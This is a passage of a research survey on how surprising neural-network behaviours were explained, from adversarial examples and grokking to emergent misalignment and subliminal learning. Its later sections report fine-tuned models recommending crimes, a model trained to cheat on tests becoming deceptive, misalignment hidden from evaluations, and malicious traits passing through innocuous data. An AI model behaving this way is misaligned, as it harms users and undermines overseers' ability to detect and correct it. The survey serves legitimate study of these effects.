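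The new network scored 63.3%, when it should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing, if the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier. In a harder version, the researchers chose the target label by a fixed rule, so that all dogs might be labelled "cat". The new network still did much better than chance, even though anything it learned from the visible shape of a dog would count against it in the test.

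| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that really do predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label on average, and non-robust if an attacker's small change $\delta$ can reverse the correlation:

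$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] < 0$$

Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize the use of such features. Different networks learn the same features, so attacks transfer between them. The experiment is clever because it tested a surprising prediction that could easily have failed.

Within three months the journal *Distill* had published several responses. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that faint traces of ordinary, robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random targets. This objection is weaker against the version with the fixed rule, where such traces would push the network towards wrong answers. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on photographs that were unaltered but all mislabelled,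 and it also did well on the original test. He argued that the original result was a special case of learning from another model's errors. Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that don't come from patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist and claimed only that non-robust features are one cause.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features help with anything besides labelling. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a labelling network trained on non-robust features alone achieved 64.5% of the accuracy it reached when trained on normal images. For a network that learned by comparing images without labels, the figure was 7.4%. They called the features shortcuts for one kind of training. But they had extracted the features from labelling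 networks, so some of this gap is expected.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as widely accepted, but argues that it overlooks adversarial examples that don't directly use such features. The paper proposes a way to tell the two kinds apart.

### Superposition as a cause

A theory about the data does not specify what happens inside the network. Two recent papers look for a mechanism in superposition, which occurs when a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A layer with 500 activations has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, so a network with thousands of features must let some directions overlap. When later layers read the strength of feature $j$ from the activations $h$, they get

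$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of each feature and $v_i$ its direction. The sum on the right is interference from other features. It stays small on ordinary images, where few features are active at once. But suppose that 200 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by just 0.05 adds 1 to the reading for "cat". The arithmetic is like Goodfellow's, with features in place of pixels.

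Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of this training, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition directly. They couldn't measure it directly either, so they used a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as a substitute. Gorton and Lewis write that there is still "no consensus" on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples.

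*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested more of the theory's predictions. When the researchers' toy networks had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction the theory predicted. The researchers could also control how often an attack on one network worked on another. The rate was 5% when the training data left networks free to arrange their features differently, and 98% when correlations in the data forced the same arrangement.

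The theory was less accurate on realistic classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into networks trained on CIFAR-10 and compared each attack's effect on the other classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes had to share two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. The explanation therefore works best in networks that the researchers had deliberately narrowed, and the narrowest layer also cut ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary, and that several causes probably contribute.

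### Batch normalization

Batch normalization is a training method that works, but its inventors seem to have been wrong about why. A network in training processes examples in batches. For each activation, the method subtracts the batch's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that the network learns:

$$y = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

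Before applying its learned scale and shift, batch normalization turns a batch with the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. It gives the same result for a batch with the values 102, 104, 106 and 108.

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 and claimed in their paper's title that it works "by reducing internal covariate shift". As *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) summarises the idea, each layer receives its input from earlier layers that change at every training step, so it has to keep adapting to a moving target, which normalization holds still. The explanation is easy to picture and fits the formula, and networks with batch normalization did train faster.

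In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation. If the method helps by keeping each layer's input stable, making the input unstable again should remove the benefit. They added noise after the normalization layers to make the input distributions shift. According to *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025), this caused no noticeable loss of performance.

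Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization smooths the loss landscape. The loss then changes less abruptly as the weights change, so the gradient remains reliable over a larger step. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) says the two explanations are complementary but smoothing is more directly testable. Given the noise experiment, that seems too favourable to the original explanation. *Bug or Feature$^2$* adds that subtracting the mean stops some networks' weights from drifting steadily negative, a benefit the inventors did not intend.

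The original explanation is still taught eight years after the test. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tells students that without batch normalization later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target", and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces the method as a remedy for internal covariate shift. Engineers lose little by believing this, because the method works whatever the reason. The explanation matters more to someone designing a replacement. Many newer networks use a simpler form of normalization that doesn't subtract the mean, so an explanation of batch normalization may not apply to them.

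### Grokking and modular addition

In 2022 Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small networks trained on arithmetic could memorise their training examples but fail on new ones, then learn to answer those correctly much later in training. The researchers called this grokking. A developer who stopped training once the network had memorised its examples would have concluded that it couldn't generalise.

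Nanda and colleagues explained one case in 2023. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their experiment, in which a one-layer network learned addition modulo 113. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13, the remainder when 126 is divided by 113. The researchers trained the network only on a sample of sums with their answers, without giving it this rule.

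The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found is easier to follow on a clock with 12 hours. The network represents each number $a$ by the position of a clock hand, as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w$ is 30° per hour. It then combines the two positions using the identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

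For 9 + 5, the hand for 9 is at 270°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1, and the hand for 5 is at 150°, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which puts the hand at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network needs no separate step to calculate the remainder, because angles repeat every 360°.

It still has to turn a position into an answer. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score

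$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score is 1 for the right answer, 2, and 0.87 for its neighbours, 1 and 3. On a circle of 113 numbers, the neighbours would score 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score. The network therefore uses several clocks whose hands turn at different speeds and adds up their scores. If the hand of a second clock moves five hours for each unit, the right answer's total is 2, its neighbours' totals are 0, and no wrong answer gets more than 1.

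The analysis also helps explain the delay. Nanda and colleagues found that the clock mechanism developed gradually while the network still got new sums wrong, and that the late jump in accuracy came as training removed the memorised answers.

Later in 2023 Zhong and colleagues found networks that do the same task differently. Their "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two hands instead of multiplying sines and cosines. For a clock of $p$ hours whose hand moves $k$ hours per unit, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives its score as

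$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k (a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the dial, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and the second is the clock score. The distance is 1 for 7 + 7, 0.5 for 9 + 5, and 0 for 10 + 4, because the hands for 10 and 4 point in opposite directions and their midpoint is the centre. A pizza network has to use its other clocks to answer 10 + 4.

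The two kinds of network give the same answers, so a researcher has to look inside to tell them apart, and even then it is easy to make a mistake. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that the clock formula accounts for 81% of the variation in an artificial set of pizza scores, so someone who tried only that formula could reasonably think it explained the network. A better test holds the difference between the two numbers fixed and checks how much the right answer's score still varies. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network.

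Researchers now dispute whether these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4 can only be 7. Each group of neurons similarly narrows down the answer, and together the groups determine it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies, and traces how this develops during training. These accounts may all be right at different levels of detail. Few behaviours of any network have been explained this completely, but these networks have only one or two layers and perform only modular addition.

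### In-context learning

In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:", it could continue with "chien". Nobody had programmed this ability, called in-context learning, into the model.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a story has introduced Marta Oyelaran and the name "Marta" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "Oyelaran". First, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, so "Oyelaran" is marked as following "Marta". The induction head then finds the token marked as following "Marta" and copies it.

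Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had causal evidence in small models, where they could alter or remove induction heads, but mainly correlations in larger ones. One of these correlations was that induction heads formed at about the same point in training as in-context learning improved.

Simple copying can't translate "dog". The colon has appeared twice before, followed by "mer" and "pain", so an induction head that matched the colon would copy one of those. Olsson and colleagues thought that some heads might match and copy in a more abstract way. Another possibility is that the translation depends mostly on different heads, called function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task, such as translating into French. Researchers identify them by copying a head's output into a prompt with uninformative examples and checking whether the model then performs the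 task.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. It found that the two kinds are distinct but correlated, so researchers who switch off induction heads can also switch off some function-vector heads and mistake their effect for that of induction heads. When the researchers separated the two kinds, function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples, especially in the larger models.

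This doesn't refute everything in the 2022 paper, because the two papers measured different things. Olsson and colleagues mostly measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones, and copying repeated names helps with that. The 2025 paper measured accuracy on tasks with a few worked examples, which is closer to what had surprised people about GPT-3. Many function-vector heads also start out as induction heads during training, so the simpler induction mechanism may be a step towards the function-vector one.

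### How the early explanations fared

For grokking and in-context learning, the table counts the first detailed mechanism, since people had offered looser ideas before.

| Puzzle | First report | Early explanation | Result of later tests | Where researchers tested the newer accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 2013 | Pockets, 2013 | Lost out to linearity, which failed a direct test in 2019 | Toy networks and small image classifiers |
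| Batch normalization | 2015 | Internal covariate shift, 2015 | Failed the noise test in 2018 | Mainly image classifiers |
| Grokking | 2022 | Clock algorithm, 2023 | Holds for some networks and not others | Networks with one or two layers |
| In-context learning | 2020 | Induction heads, 2022 | Less important than other heads in larger models | Language models with up to 6.9 billion weights |

Of the four early explanations, two failed and two hold for a narrower range of networks than they first seemed to. The explanations came with the first report or within about two years, but finding their flaws often took longer. The internal covariate shift explanation lasted three years before the noise test, and the linear one lasted five. After almost 13 years, researchers still don't agree on what causes adversarial examples.

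Measuring a lag only up to the first plausible explanation can therefore make it much too short. The same problem applies to developers' post-mortems. OpenAI's account of the goblins, for example, was less than six months old in October 2026.

The two explanations that held up best came from researchers who traced a computation through the weights. The two that failed started from a plausible picture of training or of the space of images, and each drew support from a technique that worked. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and interpretability has also had failures. These puzzles are also famous partly because they were hard, so the record for typical oddities is probably better.

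Size is a more serious limit. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, about 25 times as many as the largest model in the 2025 comparison of attention heads. Simon, Kunin and colleagues are optimistic about a general theory, but they say in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that the main obstacle is the complexity of networks rather than an inability to see inside them. The work on modular addition supports them so far. Researchers could record everything in a network that only adds, yet they still argued for several years about which algorithm it was using.

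## Two surprising effects of fine-tuning, from discovery to explanation

The older puzzles may be a poor guide to how fast researchers can explain surprises now, because most of them arose when interpretability had few tools and few people. Two surprises from 2025 are a fairer test. Both came from controlled experiments that others could repeat on small open models, and several groups were proposing causes within months.

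### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported the results of fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included praise for dictators and recommendations to commit crimes (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Betley's team named the effect emergent misalignment.

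As a control, the team also fine-tuned on secure code. This did not cause the effect, so fine-tuning on code in general was not the cause. In another control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the requests explained that it was for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The model had apparently learned from the intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

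The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the team had selected and 6% on 48 that it had registered in advance. Another model acted as judge and scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rate shifts substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold, so percentages from different experiments are hard to compare.

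### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI published a mechanism in June 2025, four months after the first report. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began by reproducing the effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect on another model, o3-mini. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspected that training was drawing on something the model had already learned.

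To find it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave them 2.1 million features. They ran the same test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen. Then they steered the model with each one, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction $v$ to the activations $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h + s\,v$$

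A positive $s$ strengthens the feature and a negative $s$ weakens it.

One feature controlled misalignment more strongly than any other. In ordinary text it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

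This suggests how fine-tuning on one subject could change a model's behaviour on others. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by all kinds of characters, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad medical advice, so strengthening the villain character reduces the loss when a model is fine-tuned on such advice. That character could then also affect the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as dictators and bank robbery.

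Steering in both directions is a good counterfactual experiment. The researchers selected the features partly for their effect, so the size of the effect is less impressive than the fact that the same features worked in many separately fine-tuned models. The explanation is still incomplete. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it produce more factual errors, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern that any single feature produced.

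The feature also revealed problems that the behavioural test missed. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature became more active with only 5% bad data, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a GPT-4o model they had trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main test too, but was more deceptive in other ways.

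Two related studies used simpler methods. As Wang and colleagues summarise them, Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each original table of weights $W_0$ alone and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the addition can push activations in, and $\alpha$ sets the addition's size. The effect persisted with a rank-one addition to a single table of weights, so a push in one direction was enough to misalign the model. One of the 14-billion-weight models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and was still 99% coherent.

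Soligo and colleagues found a direction without using a sparse autoencoder. They averaged a model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned ones. Adding the difference to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them behave better. These groups reached similar results by different methods, which is probably the best reason to believe them.

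### Why the model learns more than it needs to

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice and change in no other way. One argument for why this doesn't happen is that behaving badly in general is easier to learn. Strengthening an existing persona helps with every training example at once, whereas a narrow solution also has to confine the bad behaviour to medicine, and the loss doesn't reward that.

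In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for narrow solutions. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well while staying better behaved on other questions. This supports the argument, though there might be a narrow solution that their schedules would never reach.

Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before fine-tuning. He had an unmodified Qwen model with 14 billion weights process the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations therefore reflected who the model had been told was speaking. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including code and sport, and kept the four main directions for each. The overlap between subjects was 0.513, whereas random directions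 would give about 0.0008.

Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding these same directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. This would be expected if the model can easily learn to give bad advice only by adopting the persona, although the removal may also have interfered with learning in some other way.

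Nadaf also tested the idea that the model treats bad data as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating. If so, a fixed amount of bad data should do more harm when it covers more subjects, because an author who is wrong about everything is more clearly malicious. Nadaf found this effect, but the strongest version of the idea also predicted that the model could shift towards the persona with almost no increase in its original loss, and that prediction failed.

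The same study casts some doubt on the educational control. When Nadaf fine-tuned his model on Betley's data, it gave between 1.8% and 5.2% misaligned answers after training on the insecure code and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. The expected difference did not appear and may have been reversed, although the first training step did push the model about 7% harder towards misalignment with the insecure version. Nadaf used only one model, in which the effect is weak, but the educational control is the main evidence that intent matters, so it would be good to know how widely it holds.

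A rival account says that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training rather than bringing out a persona. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared the probabilities that three Qwen models gave to a sentence in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The model fine-tuned on insecure code gave it about the same probability as the original model from before any safety training, while the safety-trained model gave it a much lower one. Giordani also found that the insecure and educational versions of the data pulled the weights in opposing directions. However, he subtracted an average before comparing them. If that average covered both sets, two nearly identical pulls of 10 and 9 would become +0.5 and −0.5, which look like opposites.

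OpenAI had already run an experiment that counts against this account. It took a version of GPT-4o that it had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned it about as much as the ordinary version. This version had little safety training to lose, although OpenAI had still trained it to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could have eroded that training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also raises the possibility that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its personas distinct. To test this, it proposes fine-tuning on harmful data while forcing the model to preserve its other personas. If the assistant still turned harmful, the collapse would not be needed to explain the effect.

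### Where the persona comes from, and how far the fix goes

None of this explains why insecure code evokes a villain instead of, say, a careless programmer. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the persona features in four open models. They confirmed that single features could produce misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. Then they searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to those features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Neither this finding nor Anthropic's explanation of Claude's blackmail shows that a model trained without such stories would behave better.

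Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, searched for the parts of the network that produce the effect. They fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports and ranked the attention heads in each copy by their contribution to the effect. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. For medicine the rate fell only from 38.9% to 22.9%, so more than half of the effect must come from other parts of the network or be able to bypass these heads.

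Wang and colleagues found that only 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code almost completely removed the misalignment from GPT-4o, and that fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later experiments in which harmless fine-tuning hid the misalignment from general tests. The models were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the original training data, so a developer who relied on the general tests would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

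### Numbers that carry a preference for owls

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, subliminal learning. They gave a model, the teacher, a liking for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same original model, the student, on what was left. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl.

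The effect also occurred with harmful traits. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students trained on numbers from a malicious teacher were more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even after researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed other meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers could identify the trait behind them no better than chance.

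The transfer can be strong. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues found that the preference for owls transferred 60% of the time in an experiment on GPT-4.1 nano. But the effect is less consistent in open models, and in Cloud's experiments it occurred only when teacher and student were very similar, such as two fine-tuned versions of the same model.

### What the theorem shows

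Cloud's team also proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting model matters. Its core takes only a few lines if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both models start with the same weights and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount $d$. On a given input, this changes the teacher's output by about $Jd$, where $J$ records how sensitive the output is to each weight. A small gradient step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

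$$\Delta w = \eta\, J^\top J d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \cdot \Delta w = \eta\, \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. If $d$ was a small gradient step towards liking owls, copying the teacher's numbers can't make the student like owls less, and will usually make it like them slightly more.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights. The model's number output is the sum of the two weights, and its liking for owls depends only on the first. Training the teacher to like owls raises its first weight by 0.1, and so its number output by 0.1. The student is trained only on the numbers and matches them by raising each weight by 0.05, so it gains half of the teacher's increase in liking for owls. In a model with different starting weights, the weights that affect numbers may not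 affect its liking for owls.

The proof assumes identical starting weights, very small changes and plain gradient descent on the teacher's outputs. It gives the direction in which the student moves but not the distance, which leaves open whether a new preference will be noticeable. In practice, students also take many steps and usually learn from the tokens the teacher produced, not from its full set of probabilities.

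### Which numbers carry the trait

Zur and colleagues proposed a mechanism later in 2025. Tokens far outnumber the activations that represent them, so some have to share directions, as features do in superposition. Raising the probability of "owl" therefore slightly raises the probability of an unrelated number. Zur and colleagues called such pairs entangled tokens. A teacher model that favours "owl" would produce the entangled number slightly more often, and a student model that learned to produce that number would also come to favour "owl".

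They tested this by skipping the fine-tuning. When they told a Qwen model that it loved the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Entangled numbers were also unusually common in the lists from the teachers for most animals. But when the researchers stopped GPT-4.1 nano's teacher from using any token with a probability below 5%, which should remove most entangled numbers, the owl preference still transferred about 28% of the time. They concluded that these unlikely tokens did not fully explain the effect.

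Schrodi and colleagues tested the idea more directly by excluding the entangled tokens from the training data, and the traits still transferred. They attributed the effect to divergence tokens, those at which teachers with different preferences would have made different choices. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when Schrodi's team stopped the student from learning from those tokens.

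This experiment counts strongly against entangled tokens as the main cause. It is weaker evidence for divergence tokens as an explanation, because they are by definition the places where the data depends on the teacher's preference, and it would have been very surprising if the student had learned that preference from the other tokens. The result shows where the signal is, but not how training on a few unusual digits makes the student prefer owls.

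Entanglement can still carry a trait in some conditions. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, in an artificial version of the task, the real overlap between tokens gave substantial transfer, and nothing transferred when the researchers removed it. The paper doesn't claim that this is the main route for preferences. *was it owl a dream*, an informal post about one night's work, is more sceptical. It found no sign of entangled numbers building up through the layers of a small Llama model. Its author suspected that the numbers selected for the largest increases were mostly noise, and called the result inconclusive.

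### From digits to a direction

In June 2026, 11 months after the discovery, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, including Neel Nanda, published *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, which proposed an explanation for how the numbers change the student. They measured how the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's average activations, and called this shift the teacher's vector. When they removed the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. They also added the vector to a model without the instruction, and that model's numbers taught students the preference.

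Fine-tuning on the numbers gave the student a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed over half of the preference. The explanation is that a cat vector affects everything the teacher writes, including its numbers, and the easiest way for a student to reproduce those numbers is to learn the vector, which also gives it the preference.

This account predicted which traits would transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the teacher's vector to an ordinary Qwen model and recorded how often the model then named the animal. This rate correlated at 0.75 with how well the preference transferred through numbers. Neither method worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. For peacocks, adding the vector worked, but the preference transferred through numbers only after five times as much training.

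It also suggests why the student has to start from the same model. A vector's effect on numbers is a quirk of one network, so there is no reason to expect a cat vector to help another network predict them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a recent exception, in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. Perhaps broader answers convey more of the vector's ordinary meaning.

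The account fits the theorem imperfectly. Blank and colleagues found that gradients on the teacher's numbers pointed slightly towards its vector, as expected. But plain gradient descent, which the theorem assumes, did not transfer the preference in their language models, because a small fraction of weights with very large gradients drowned out the signal. The preference transferred only with methods that adjust the step size for each weight. Another group has reported success with plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not replicate it, and they have no principled explanation for why the adjustment matters.

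Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain how such a weak signal can accumulate. For each list of numbers $r$, they compared its probability under the teacher's biased prompt with its average log-probability under neutral ones:

$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{biased prompt}) - \text{average of } \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

A list that is 2% more likely under the owl prompt has a gap of about 0.02, far too small to identify the teacher. But training on 10,000 lists whose gaps mostly have the same sign can change a student substantially. A list's gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the effect of a single training step on that list. When the researchers grouped the lists by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. They then penalised movement in the trait's direction during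 training, which reduced malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%.

### A general effect or a fragile one

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a general property of language models. In their experiments it depended on the LoRA rank. A preference for wolves, for example, rose from a baseline of 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32 but only to 10.3% at rank 512. Subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights directly, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models.

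The effect depended even more on the system prompt. One student, trained with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with a prompt that identified it as Qwen. When the researchers trained and tested students with the Qwen prompt, applying the fine-tuned changes only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the preference for cats or eagles. The students had attached the preference to a part of the prompt that was present throughout training.

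On the other hand, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal learning on seven new tasks and treats it as general. Both descriptions could be right, since an effect can occur in many settings yet disappear easily in each. The groups also disagree on some basic observations. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, whereas Liu and colleagues saw a weak version. Cloud's most consistent results came from models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the fine-tuning method, so outsiders can't check whether those results are an artefact of LoRA too.

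### How the two explanations compare

Both effects had a proposed mechanism within six months, much sooner than attention sinks or glitch tokens. The mechanism for emergent misalignment has held up better. Later groups found similar directions in other models, and researchers mainly disagree about why training strengthens them. For subliminal learning, entangled tokens failed as a general explanation, and researchers took nearly a year to find a mechanism that accounted for most of the effect. Even so, they used it to predict which animals would transfer, a more precise prediction than any made with the persona account.

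These were favourable cases. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew which behaviour to look for, could measure it easily, and could compare the model before and after a short period of fine-tuning. OpenAI's goblins had also spread beyond the condition that rewarded them, but the company had to search a much longer training process with many rewards, and it has not yet published a mechanism.

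## What interpretability tools recover, and which findings failed later checks

Without a short, known change to study, researchers have to search the finished network for the mechanism of a behaviour such as OpenAI's goblins. How much they find depends on their tools, and several popular tools have turned out to show less than their users thought.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest tool is a linear probe, which tests whether a network's activations contain one particular piece of information. To detect harmful requests, for example, a researcher collects harmful and harmless ones, records the activations $h$ that each produces at some layer, and fits a weight for every activation so that

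$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the others. Probes are cheap and often accurate, but they find only what somebody thought to label. Nobody at OpenAI would have trained a goblin probe before the goblins appeared. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard method, which rebuilds each set of activations from a few features. The autoencoder computes a strength $f_i$ for every candidate feature and adds up the features' directions in proportion:

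$$f = \max(0,\, W_{\text{enc}} h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + c$$

Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activations $\hat h$ plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The penalty keeps nearly all the features at zero for any one token. A person or another AI model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names it.

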